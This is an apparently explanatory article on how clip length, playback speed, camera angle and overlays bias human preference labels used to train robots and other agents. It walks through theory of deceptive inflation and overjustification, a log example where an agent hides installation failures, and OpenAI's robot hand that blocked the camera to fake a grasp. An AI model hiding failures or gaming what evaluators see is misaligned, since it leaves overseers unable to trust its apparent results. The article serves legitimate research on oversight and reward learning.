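# How clip length, speed and camera angle bias human preference labels

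## From a video clip to a preference label

Learning from human preferences is a method for training AI systems on tasks where success is easy to recognise and hard to define. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour and say which is better. A program learns to predict their answers, and its predictions become the score that the system learns to raise. The examples are written replies for chatbots, and usually short videos for robots, simulated bodies and game-playing programs.

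Someone has to choose when such a video starts and stops, how fast it plays and where the camera is placed. Sometimes these choices shift people's judgments in a consistent direction even though the behaviour stays the same. Such a shift is a display effect. The question throughout is how large display effects are and in which direction they shift judgments.

### One round of comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested the procedure on simulated robots and Atari games, and much later work on robots follows it. An agent, such as a simulated robot, chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, while the software records every observation and action. The software cuts two clips from these recordings, each one to two seconds long, and plays them to a rater. The rater picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell",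 and that answer is the preference label. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards the pairs that the rater could not compare.

Next the software fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each moment of behaviour a number. The numbers over a clip add up to a total, and the predicted choice depends on the two totals, R₁ and R₂:

P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

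This is the Bradley-Terry formula, proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the totals are 3 and 2, exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) is about 7.4, so the chance that the rater prefers the first clip is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 73%. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same result, because only the difference between the totals matters. Fitting the model means adjusting the network until its percentages match the labels as closely as possible. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the policy so that the agent collects more predicted reward. The new policy produces new recordings, and the cycle repeats.

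Raters see very little of what the agent does. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of experience. Nine hundred pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes of footage, or about one per cent of those 70 hours. The reward model is trained on that one per cent and scores the rest, so when the clips mislead a rater, the error also affects the scores for behaviour the rater never saw.

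The procedure is still in use. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used the same formula in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* to train real robot arms to fold shorts and lay a table. Unlike in the older method, their raters watched whole attempts instead of short segments, and judged each pair on several criteria, such as speed and carefulness, instead of giving one overall verdict.

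The formula has no term for how a clip is displayed. In the 2017 robot tasks, the reward model used recorded observations and actions, while the rater watched a video. If the video makes one kind of motion look better than it was, the fitting can only account for the difference by raising the reward for that motion. The researchers did allow for one difference between the recorded data and what a rater could see. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints). *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the longer version of the paper, explains that the researchers dropped this penalty because a person watching cannot directly see torque.

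### Choices made before anyone watches

Before a rater sees anything, someone has settled these points:

- where the clip starts and where it ends
- how fast it plays
- the viewpoint, meaning the camera's position, direction and field of view
- the resolution
- how many times the rater may watch
- whether the picture carries any added cues

Some of these look like technical details until one reads the instructions that raters get. The contractors in the 2017 Atari experiments had to judge only what they witnessed in the clip. If a clip began just after the agent's death, they were to treat it as "purely average play". If it might contain even one frame of the agent dying, it was "definitely bad". At 15 frames per second, moving the cut by a fifteenth of a second could turn the first verdict into the second. (The clips were this short by design: the team found longer ones more helpful per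 clip but less helpful per frame.)

Camera framing affected the labels just as directly. One task in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* was to keep a pendulum upright, and the pendulum often left the side of the screen. The instructions were to rank a pendulum that was visible, and had not fallen, above one that the rater could not see. That may well be sensible for this task, but it means the agent earns reward partly for keeping the pendulum on screen.

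Videos of the same behaviour can have very different viewpoints. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed people a wheeled robot driving past a person, and made two videos of each drive. One showed the whole path from above, with a wooden mannequin marking where the person stood. The other was shot from the person's position and turned to follow the robot, with a vertical field of view of 60 degrees. A camera at floor level also introduces occlusion, where an object, a body or the edge of the frame hides something relevant. In the best-known case, OpenAI caught a robot hand placing itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp it.

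Both driving videos measured 720 by 404 pixels, and participants watched the two drives in a pair one after the other and could not replay them. By contrast, people in the user study for *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) could replay a robot's movement as often as they liked and switch between top, side and front views, but they typed corrections instead of choosing between clips.

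Cues added to a clip range from harmless to nearly decisive. OpenAI drew thick white lines into the grasping scene to help raters judge depth. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animations of robots with each clip's cumulative return (its score under the task's true reward) printed above it. The researchers meant the number as a tiebreaker for doubtful pairs, and they report that in comparisons of this kind most people preferred the clip with the lower number. Still, a rater who follows the number in a close case is copying the score instead of judging the motion. The 2017 team blacked out the score in all seven Atari games, so that the learning system had to work out the reward from the play.

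### Speed, viewing time and amount of action

Playback speed differs from the other choices because nobody can change it alone. The speed factor is playback speed divided by real speed: 0.25 is four times slower than life, 2 is twice as fast. Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues (2025), in *Time and video speed perception*, give the relation that ties it to the two durations involved:

original duration = clip duration × speed factor

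The original duration is how long the filmed action took, and the clip duration is how long the video takes to watch. A 5-second clip at a speed factor of 2 shows 10 seconds of action. A 3-second action at a speed factor of 0.25 takes 12 seconds to watch, since 12 × 0.25 = 3.

When an experimenter slows a clip down, viewers either watch the whole action for longer or watch for the same time and see less of it. Two studies of football officials each took one of these approaches. Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, kept the action constant, so the average clip grew from 3.08 seconds in real time to 12.32 seconds in slow motion. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, kept the clip at 6 seconds. Their real-time version covered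 six seconds of play, and their quarter-speed version covered only one and a half, centred on the key moment, such as the contact in a tackle. They chose this format because it is close to what officials see in a real video review.

Neither design isolates speed. Different verdicts may come from the extra nine seconds of viewing in the first design, or from the missing build-up and aftermath in the second. Playing the real-time clip four times in a row would fill the same 12 seconds, but then the number of viewings would differ. When two studies of slow motion disagree, it helps to check first which quantity each one held fixed.

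Clip length has a milder form of the same problem. At real speed, a clip takes as long to watch as the behaviour took to happen, so a longer clip increases both the amount of behaviour the rater sees and the time they spend watching it.

### Why more labels do not help

To allow for rater mistakes, Christiano and colleagues (2017) assumed that 10% of answers are uniformly random. This lowers the predicted 73% in the worked example to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, however much the clips differ. The assumption accounts for slips of attention and wrong key presses, but not for a bias shared by a whole group of raters.

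The JCGM, the international committee behind the official vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, with an average that people generally assume to be zero. A display effect is a systematic error, which the JCGM defines as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner".

Collecting more labels reduces random error but not the bias from camera angle. Suppose raters would split 50 to 50 between two behaviours if they could see everything, but the camera angle moves the true split to 53 to 47. With 100 independent labels, the random error in the measured share is about 5 percentage points, so the 3-point shift is hard to distinguish from noise. With 10,000 labels, the random error falls to half a point, but the shift is still 3 points and looks like a reliable finding about what people prefer.

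*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) traces the effect of such a shift through the rest of training. The paper concerns stress in raters who label text, and it presents a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, not yet backed by measurements. But the algebra applies whatever the source of the shift. If a fraction f of the labels comes from conditions that move the preference by δ, the pooled preference moves by f × δ. With a fifth of the labels affected and a δ of 15 points, that is 3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a move from 0.50 to 0.53 creates a gap of about 0.12 between the fitted rewards of two behaviours that deserve equal scores.

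Training can then widen the gap. Language models are commonly trained with a penalty of strength λ that keeps the policy near its starting point. If training reached the optimum under this penalty, the odds of the favoured behaviour would grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

f is likely to be larger for display effects than in their example. Stress varies between raters, but every rater on a project may watch through the same camera at the same speed, in which case f is 1. The usual quality check, whether raters agree, would then miss the problem, because raters misled in the same way by the same picture will agree very well.

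*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports a simulation that supports the same conclusion. Models that learn to predict human ratings tolerated some random noise in their training data, but ratings that were consistently too high or too low did more damage. The raters were artificial, so the result is evidence about the effect of systematic error once it is in the data, not about how often real raters produce it.

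### Evidence from football, courts and police video

Measuring a display effect requires showing the same behaviour in different ways. Machine-learning researchers have seldom done this; de Heuvel and colleagues called systematic comparisons between virtual reality and ordinary video "sparse". Psychologists have done it much more, because sports leagues and courts rely on video and their verdicts matter to people. In these experiments, different viewers see the same tackle or police encounter at different speeds or from different cameras, so any systematic difference in their verdicts comes from how it was shown.

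These studies usually measure something other than preference. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent*, compared footage from an officer's chest with footage from a dashboard-style camera, and asked about intent, blame, punishment and whether to indict. Mather and Breivik asked 80 officials how heavy a contact was, whether it was deliberate and what sanction it deserved. Spitz and colleagues had 88 elite referees choose between no card, a yellow card and a red card, and compared their answers with an expert panel's reference decisions. Although the panel could watch each clip repeatedly and at both speeds, the researchers treat "accuracy" only as agreement with the panel. When a rater chooses between two robot clips, there is usually no expert ruling to compare the choice with.

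A referee judges one incident at a time, so a display that makes every incident look more deliberate changes the results, but a preference label depends only on the difference between two clips. If slow motion adds half a point to both totals in the example above, 3 and 2 become 3.5 and 2.5, and the prediction stays at 73%. If it adds half a point to the second clip alone, perhaps because slowing the picture hides a jerky movement, the prediction drops to 62%. A study can therefore show that slow motion raises ratings of intent in general without showing that it would change any choice between two clips played at the same speed. People who collect labels should worry about effects that depend on what the clip contains. Camera position is the most likely source of these, since two clips can share a viewpoint and still differ in how much of the action it hides.

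## What theory predicts when raters see only part of the behaviour

Raters judge the behaviour they think they are watching, which can differ greatly from what the agent did if the camera hid a missed grasp or the clip ended just before a crash. When it does, the reward model learns the wrong preference even though the rater answered sincerely.

### Labels follow what the rater believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this problem into mathematical form. Let s stand for everything that happened in a clip, and G(s) for its return, the total reward it deserves. The rater does not see s. They see an observation o, such as a video, and form a belief about what lies behind it. The belief, B(s | o), gives a probability to each course of events that could have produced the picture. The rater values the clip at the average return over those possibilities:

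value to the rater = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

They then choose between two clips by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages in place of R₁ and R₂.

The standard fitting procedure does not model the rater's beliefs about what happened. It assigns the rater's value for the video to the recorded events, so a real grasp and a near miss that look identical on video get the same reward. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given sequence of events always produces the same video and labels are unlimited, training favours the policy with the highest apparent return, rather than the highest true return that the designers wanted. Apparent return is the average value raters give to what they see of the policy's behaviour.

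Unlike real raters, the raters in this model weigh every possibility and average correctly. The researchers call this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as the model predicts. They also describe one case in which a partial view does no harm, though no labelling project has the raters it requires. A rater who knew exactly which policy had made a clip, and who reasoned perfectly about its environment, could give correct feedback without watching anything, by working out how well that policy does on average.

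### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Raters can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error of a course of events is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Averaged over everything a policy does, this gives:

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

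Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy, which in their main result is the best policy by true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return than the reference. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true return, which means that it trades performance for a good impression. Neither definition requires intent, so a policy can meet the first one without representing the rater at all.

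By the main theorem, if the best-looking policy is not the truly best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above. The best-looking policy has a lower true return than the best policy but a higher apparent return, so overestimation minus underestimation must be larger for it. It must therefore have higher overestimation, lower underestimation or both.

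*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality that is easier to use. A worse policy can rank above a better one only if the raters' errors favour it by at least the difference in true return. If it is 5 points worse, the errors must raise its score relative to the better policy's by at least 5 points. Small errors in what raters see can therefore promote only slightly worse policies, unless the errors grow as training selects for them.

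One of the examples in *When Your AIs Deceive You* uses a text log instead of a video, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. An agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure costs 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and then a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so these cost an extra r points. Take r = 1 and an even chance that the installation works:

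- With errors logged, the agent ends on 11 or −4, an average of 3.5.
- With errors suppressed, it ends on 11 or −5, an average of 3.

Logging errors has the higher true return. But after a suppressed failure, the rater sees a log that mentions only the drivers and can't tell whether the agent hid a failure, for a total of −5, or stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1. A rater who finds these equally likely values the log at −2, which is higher than the −4 for a logged failure. Suppressing errors therefore has an apparent return of 4.5, and training selects it.

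Suppression is the better strategy for the agent whenever the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure is below 5 / (5 + r), which is 83% here. In simulations, the trained agent switched behaviour at exactly this threshold.

Raters can also be too suspicious. Suppose the installation works so rarely that the agent should stop after installing the drivers. If it stops, its log looks the same as the log of an agent that hid a failure, so a very suspicious rater marks it down. Training then produces an agent that attempts the installation anyway and leaves every error visible, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a log that might be hiding one. This is called overjustification. On video, a robot might hold up each object to the camera before putting it away, which would slow it down.

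### An illustrative case of occlusion

The simplest video example has a robot hand and a fixed camera, much like OpenAI's grasping robot. In this example, which uses invented numbers, Policy A grasps the object in 60% of clips and looks successful in exactly those clips. Policy B never grasps the object, but it places its hand between the camera and the object and looks successful in 95% of clips. Raters compare one clip from each policy, choose the one that looks successful, and split ties evenly.

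| What the rater sees | Chance | B's share of the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Only B looks successful | 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% | 38% |
| Only A looks successful | 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% | 0% |
| Both look successful, or neither does | 57% + 2% = 59% | 29.5% |

B wins 67.5% of comparisons. If raters could see the object from all sides, they would choose A in the 60% of pairs where A succeeds and split evenly between A and B in the rest, so A would win 80%.

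As with any systematic error, extra labels make the wrong answer more certain. A majority favours B about 87% of the time with 9 comparisons, about 97% with 25, and more than 99.9% with 101.

Sceptical raters would not solve this problem, though they did in the CUDA example. If raters thought that only half of all apparent grasps were real, a clip with an apparent grasp would still be more likely to show a real one than a clip with an obvious miss, so they would make the same choices. Scepticism helped with the log because the agent had an honest alternative that looked different. Here A's real grasps and B's fake ones look the same, so raters would doubt both equally. Raters need a second camera or some other evidence about the object.

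### What can be recovered by modelling the rater

The fitting procedure could also take the rater's beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues show that if the designers knew B(s | o) exactly, they could recover the true return from the labels up to an additive constant, which does not affect the choice of policy, and a term called the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of all the changes one could make to the reward without altering the rater's average for any picture. For example, if two events always appear in the same picture, the designers can learn only their weighted average, however many labels they collect.

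In some cases the ambiguity is zero, so the true return can be recovered. It can't be recovered in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The labels are therefore compatible with a reward that prefers suppression.

The researchers tested the correction with a simulated rater in four settings. Standard training chose a wrong policy in all four. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because, in theory, ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the return. But somebody still has to specify a probability for every course of events behind every picture, and these probabilities can differ between raters.

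Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make that job smaller. People notice features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, rather than assigning probabilities to whole sequences of events. The model therefore describes a belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each one is present. If the rater praises a clip because they believe the ball was grasped, the software can credit grasping instead of whatever the hand actually did. In the example with policies A and B, this would reverse the outcome, because grasping earns the reward and the recordings show that B never grasps, so A wins.

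The ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs across all the clips span every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré also show that the designers can use an inexact belief model, as long as it can represent everything the true one could. They suggest building such a model from large pretrained models. The paper is theoretical and does not show that the proposal works on real raters.

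Li and colleagues doubt that hand-specified beliefs can work at all in open-ended tasks. Their method leaves the rater's view incomplete and adds a monitor, a second model that reads the full record of the agent's actions and looks for deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's accusations, and the agent loses reward for each one the verifier confirms. In theory, this removes the agent's incentive to deceive if the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the raters' errors and the verifier is accurate enough not to rate a false report above a true one. In tests with small language models, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task.

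Those agents work in text, where a complete record is easy to obtain. A complete record is also available for a simulated robot, since the simulator tracks whether the fingers touched the ball. For a real robot, the fullest record available may come from other sensors, which have blind spots of their own.

### When the clip leaves out the loss

A clip can also hide behaviour by starting too late or ending too early. In another invented example, two policies each run for 50 steps. Policy X earns 1 point per step but loses 40 points at step 40. Policy Y earns half a point per step and never loses any. Over the whole episode, X scores 10 points and Y scores 25, so Y is better.

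Now suppose raters see the same 25-step stretch from both and choose the one with the higher total. There are 26 possible stretches, starting at steps 1 to 26. The 15 that start at step 15 or earlier end before the loss, and X leads 25 to 12.5 in each of them. The other 11 include the loss. If the software picks stretches at random, X wins 58% of comparisons.

| Clip length in steps | Possible clips | Clips that include the loss | Comparisons won by X |
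|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 41 | 10 | 76% |
| 25 | 26 | 11 | 58% |
| 30 | 21 | 11 | 48% |
| 40 | 11 | 11 | 0% |

The position of the loss matters as well as the length of the clip. If the loss had come at step 50, only one of the 26 stretches would have included it, and X would have won 96% of comparisons. Random cutting under-represents the beginning and end of an episode, which is a problem for tasks such as stacking or pouring, where the outcome is often decided in the last moments.

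Anyone who ranks policies by counting wins will therefore rank these two wrongly. A reward model can do better because it scores each step, and those scores can be added up over a whole episode even if no rater has watched all of it. It can learn from clips without the loss that X's ordinary steps are better than Y's, and from clips with the loss that the event at step 40 was bad. The summed scores may well rank the two policies correctly, provided that the event appears in some labelled clips and that the model's inputs distinguish it from an ordinary step.

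Even then, the labels may not show how large the loss was. Suppose raters always choose the clip with the higher total. Their choices between 25-step clips show that the loss is larger than X's 12.5-point lead. But over 50 steps X builds a lead of 25 points, so Y is the better policy only if the loss is larger than 25. A reward model that estimated the loss at 20 points would fit every label and still score X higher, by 30 points to 25.

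*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a gamble to prove that even error-free labels can fail to determine the best choice. An agent can take a safe option worth nothing, or accept an even chance of losing 10 points or winning some other amount. Error-free labels rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss. That ranking is the same whether the win is worth 9 points or 11, yet the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth 11, and the labels don't record the size of the win. How much such labels leave undetermined in general is not fully settled. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a bound for error-free comparisons but no exact description.

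Raters' mistakes help show how far apart two clips are in value, because under the Bradley-Terry formula raters make more errors when the values are close. In practice, errors soon become too rare to measure as the gap grows. If the loss is 20 points, a rater should wrongly prefer X's clip about once in 1,800 comparisons. If it is 40, they should do so about once in a trillion. A few hundred labels are too few to distinguish these rates, and if one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the random answers hide the difference.

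Longer clips would solve the problem in this example, but they make it harder to tell which steps the rater liked, because each answer has to be divided among more of them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories despite this drawback, partly because of doubts about what people are judging when they see only a segment.

### The reward in the clip or the quality of the choices

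The arithmetic for X and Y was based on the partial return model, in which a rater adds up the reward within the clip. The standard formula also depends on this model. Knox and colleagues think it describes people poorly. They propose that raters judge by regret, meaning how far the choices in the clip fell short of the best available.

To define regret, let V be the most reward that an agent could still collect from a given situation if it did everything right from then on. In a task without chance events:

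regret = V at the start − (reward in the clip + V at the end)

A clip of perfect choices has zero regret, however bad the starting situation. The choice between two clips follows the same formula as before, except that lower regret is better.

Their illustration compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives at the wall and the clip stops just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, a car that was already in trouble ends up with only a scrape. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the penalty is 100 points for the crash and 5 for the scrape. The first clip contains no penalty, so its partial return is 0. Its regret is 100, because V fell from 0 to −100. The second clip has a partial return of −5, but its regret is 0 because a scrape was the best possible result from where the car started. Under partial return, raters should favour the clip of the car that is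 about to crash, though most people presumably would not.

The gap in regret between two clips equals the gap in partial return plus the gap in how much V changed from start to end. If both clips start in the same situation and run until the task is over, the models make identical predictions, because V is the same at both starts and nothing remains to be earned at either end. The disagreement can be large for short clips taken from the middle of a task. Such a clip contains little reward, but nearly everything that matters may depend on where it leaves the agent, so the change in V can easily outweigh the partial return. For example, in a task that deducts one point per step until the agent reaches a goal, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2.

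Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching a delivery game to 143 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the game, a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and every move uses fuel. The workers then compared pairs of three-move clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task or had preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

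They scored each model by its average prediction error, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. This means the partial return model typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 56%. Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Assuming that some answers were purely random, as Christiano and colleagues had done for 10% of answers, did not improve either model's fit.

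A more flexible model, which weighted each component separately, scored 0.55. It weighted the situation at the end of the clip almost as heavily as the reward within the clip, and the situation at the start about half as heavily. People seem to care a good deal about the situation the agent ends up in, and rather less about how good its starting situation was, so the choice of where to end a clip deserves particular care.

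This evidence has limits. The researchers chose many pairs on which the models disagree, so the choice of model matters more often in these data than it usually would. They also added a second batch of pairs to help the partial return model, which had done worse than random behaviour without it. The workers knew the rules and the points, but a rater watching an unfamiliar robot may have little idea what the best available action was. In simulations where each model produced its own labels, longer clips narrowed the gap in performance between the two models, and at 20 steps they were about equal.

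*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that if raters do judge by regret, the usual software learns how each action compares with the best one and wrongly stores that measure as the action's reward.

### Beliefs about what happens next

Judging by regret requires the rater to know what the best choice was. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people build AI systems partly for tasks where they do not know the best choice. Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A rater who wrongly believes the left edge connects to the right edge will approve when the robot heads left, since that looks like a shortcut. Software built on the assumption that the rater understands the grid will infer that something valuable is on the left.

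Their alternative adds the rater's own forecast, right or wrong, to the reward in the clip:

bootstrapped return = reward in the clip + what the rater expects to follow

The software learns the reward and the forecast separately, so it can keep the reward and discard the forecast. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated raters who had the same goal but different beliefs about the walls, and recovered the same reward from both. This took roughly 15,000 comparisons of very short clips, even though the grid had only 25 squares. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, because the forecasts then cancel.

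The forecast also depends on which policy the rater thinks will be acting. Regret compares the agent with an optimal one. *SP3O* (2026) instead assumes that raters learn how the current policy behaves and imagine it continuing the same way. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that software should record which policy produced each clip, since it may otherwise treat a weak policy's actions as optimal.

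These distinctions change the result for X and Y. A rater who correctly foresaw the loss at step 40 would prefer Y in all 26 stretches, including the 15 that end too soon to show it. A rater with no warning would prefer X in those 15. Whether a short clip misleads raters therefore depends on whether it contains signs of what is coming and whether raters can recognise them. It is easier to see that a car is heading for a wall than that a motor is slowly overheating.

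If raters judge a clip by how they expect the episode to turn out, however, training rewards the policy for looking promising when the clip ends. *RLHS* (2025) describes this problem in chatbots that advise customers. When people rate the advice before acting on it, training can encourage the chatbot to manipulate their expectations. The paper proposes simulating what happens after the person takes the advice and showing them the outcome before asking for a rating. For robot clips, the equivalent would be to show raters how the episode ended before they judge a segment from the middle. They would no longer have to guess the outcome, but they may rate good choices poorly when bad luck spoils the result.

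*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows that the way raters judge clips is partly a product of the interface, whereas all of these models treat it as something to discover. The study again used the delivery game, with 124 people in three groups. One group saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret, and the third saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers. The preferences of both groups that saw numbers shifted significantly towards the quantity they had been shown, although the clips and rules were the same for everyone.

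Real projects cannot show raters these numbers because they do not know the true reward. They can train raters or reword the question, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried both. Training people to judge by either partial return or regret worked within the delivery game, but only the partial return training carried over to a different game. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret takes more effort to work out and raters in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question alone had some effect, but it was significant only for certain models in certain settings.

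## A robot that hid its failure from the camera, and similar cases

Training sometimes produces a policy that looks right only from the camera's angle. The best-known example with human raters comes from OpenAI's blog post of 13 June 2017 announcing its work on learning from preferences. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. OpenAI described this as a policy that tricked the evaluators, and then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

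The published record consists of two sentences and an animation in a blog post. The post does not give the number of training runs or labels, or how often raters mistook a blocked view for a grasp before and after the fix. It presents the lines as the solution but does not report how well they worked or how the team noticed the problem. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* describes eight standard robot tasks and a few new behaviours, none of which involves grasping. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case in a collection of 26 surprising AI behaviours, using the same blog post as its source.

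### Why one camera was not enough

A camera records the direction of each point in a scene but not its distance, so a hand can cover the same part of a ball in the picture whether it touches the ball or stops well short of it.

Apparent size gives some information about distance, but not much when the gap is small. Suppose a ball is 100 cm from the camera and the robot's hand is 10 cm wide. If the hand misses by 2 cm to the side, it appears off by a fifth of its width. If it stops 2 cm short, on the camera's side of the ball, it looks 2% larger than it would at the ball. A rater watching a one-second clip would probably notice the sideways miss and overlook the gap in depth.

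When the hand hides part of the ball, the rater can tell that the hand is closer to the camera but not whether it is holding the ball, because the fingers also hide part of the ball in many real grasps. A ball that rose with the hand would be much better evidence of a grasp.

OpenAI does not explain how the white lines convey depth. Presumably a viewer can compare the hand's position with the lines, which are at fixed places in the scene. This would help a rater notice that the hand is at the wrong distance, but the fingers would still be hidden. A second camera at the side would help more, because it would show the 2 cm gap in depth as a sideways gap in the picture.

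*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) measured how much extra camera views help an automatic scorer. The test set was 180 recordings of real robots stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt or clearing a desktop, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. The scorer classified 83.9% of them correctly from a single view and 92.8% from several views, or 29 errors against 13. The paper attributes the improvement to occlusion, because when an object blocks one camera, another can still record what happened. Human raters may gain more or less from a second view.

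### How training finds a blocked view

The robot could learn this behavior without intending to deceive. It acts randomly at the start of training, and in some clips its hand happens to overlap the object on screen. Raters prefer these clips to ones where the hand waves about in empty space, so training makes the overlapping arm positions more common.

The robot can also block the view by accident more easily than it can grasp the ball. The hand only has to be somewhere between the camera and the ball to block the view, while a grasp requires the right distance and fingers that close at the right moment. In the example above, if raters overlook a 10% difference in apparent size, the hand can stop up to 9 cm short of the ball.

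A fake grasp doesn't have to look better than a real one to become more common during training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses training that raises a learned score under a penalty of strength λ for straying from the starting policy. At the optimum, training multiplies each behaviour's starting frequency by exp(score/λ), then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. A behaviour therefore tends to spread if it scores better than the behaviours it can replace, most of which are obvious failures early in training.

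Here is an example with invented scores and a λ of 0.25:

| Behaviour | Score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious miss | 0 | 90% | 18% |
| Hand blocks the view | 0.9 | 8% | 60% |
| Real grasp | 1 | 2% | 22% |

Real grasps have the highest score and become eleven times as common. A team that tracked only the success rate would be pleased, although most attempts are now fakes. (The robot tasks in the 2017 paper used an algorithm without this particular penalty, so the example shows how such a policy can spread rather than what the numbers were.)

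The 2017 method collects fresh labels throughout training so that raters can mark down policies that exploit the reward model, but this works only if raters can see the problem. When the researchers used only labels from the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. Raters can see that behaviour, but a rater whose view of the gap between hand and ball is blocked will approve every time. The software also tends to select pairs of clips for which several reward models make different predictions. After consistent approval from raters, those predictions would differ little, so the software would be less likely to select clips of the behaviour.

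Another possible explanation is that the robot itself could not judge depth. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) gives an example with no raters. A simulated arm had to pick up a block using a single camera image of 84 by 84 pixels, and the simulator rewarded it only if the block was in the gripper and more than 10 cm up. A policy trained by a standard method often stopped with the gripper in front of the block, which looked like a reasonable grasp from the camera. The policy had failed to learn where the block was, and it was not exploiting a judge, since stopping there earned no reward. Another policy, whose training also used the block's true position, succeeded almost every time.

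A robot can therefore appear to fake a grasp for reasons other than raters' mistakes. In OpenAI's case, the fix suggests that raters' mistakes were the cause. The team added the lines to help the raters, and better labels would not have fixed the problem if the robot had been unable to locate the object. This inference would be weaker if the robot's own input also included the lines, which the post doesn't specify.

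### Scorers trained on human labels

Few published cases involve a human rater and a camera. Dharna and colleagues list six cases under gamed training signals, and only the one with OpenAI's robot had a human judge. Most of the recent evidence comes from software that judges video. Some of this software learned from human labels, so its mistakes may reflect what people overlook, but they may equally come from the software itself.

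The closest recent parallel is in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026). Li, Lin and colleagues trained world models, which in this case generate videos of a robot carrying out an instruction, to do well on two existing video scorers. One was VideoAlign, which was trained on people's choices between pairs of videos (*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, 2025).

When the researchers inspected the results, they found high-scoring videos in which blur, shadows or occlusion hid physical defects. In one example, a two-armed robot was instructed to pick up a red can and a silver can and move them to opposite sides of a tray. VideoAlign gave the video 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality, but only 0.35 for how well it matched the instruction. The defects did not lower the visual score much, but VideoAlign did not rate the video a success overall.

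It is also unclear whether training made such videos more common. The scores mostly stayed within a narrow range during training, and the researchers do not report how often occlusion occurred before or after. Their examples show that a scorer trained on human choices can give a high visual quality score to a video whose defects are hidden, but they are weaker evidence that a policy learned to hide defects.

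The proposed fix is a new automatic judge that inspects selected frames and gives no reward if it cannot verify an essential part of the task, even if it has not established that the robot failed. The 2017 software discarded "can't tell" pairs, so a policy lost nothing by producing clips that nobody could judge. Giving such clips zero removes that protection, but it also penalises a robot that did the job out of view.

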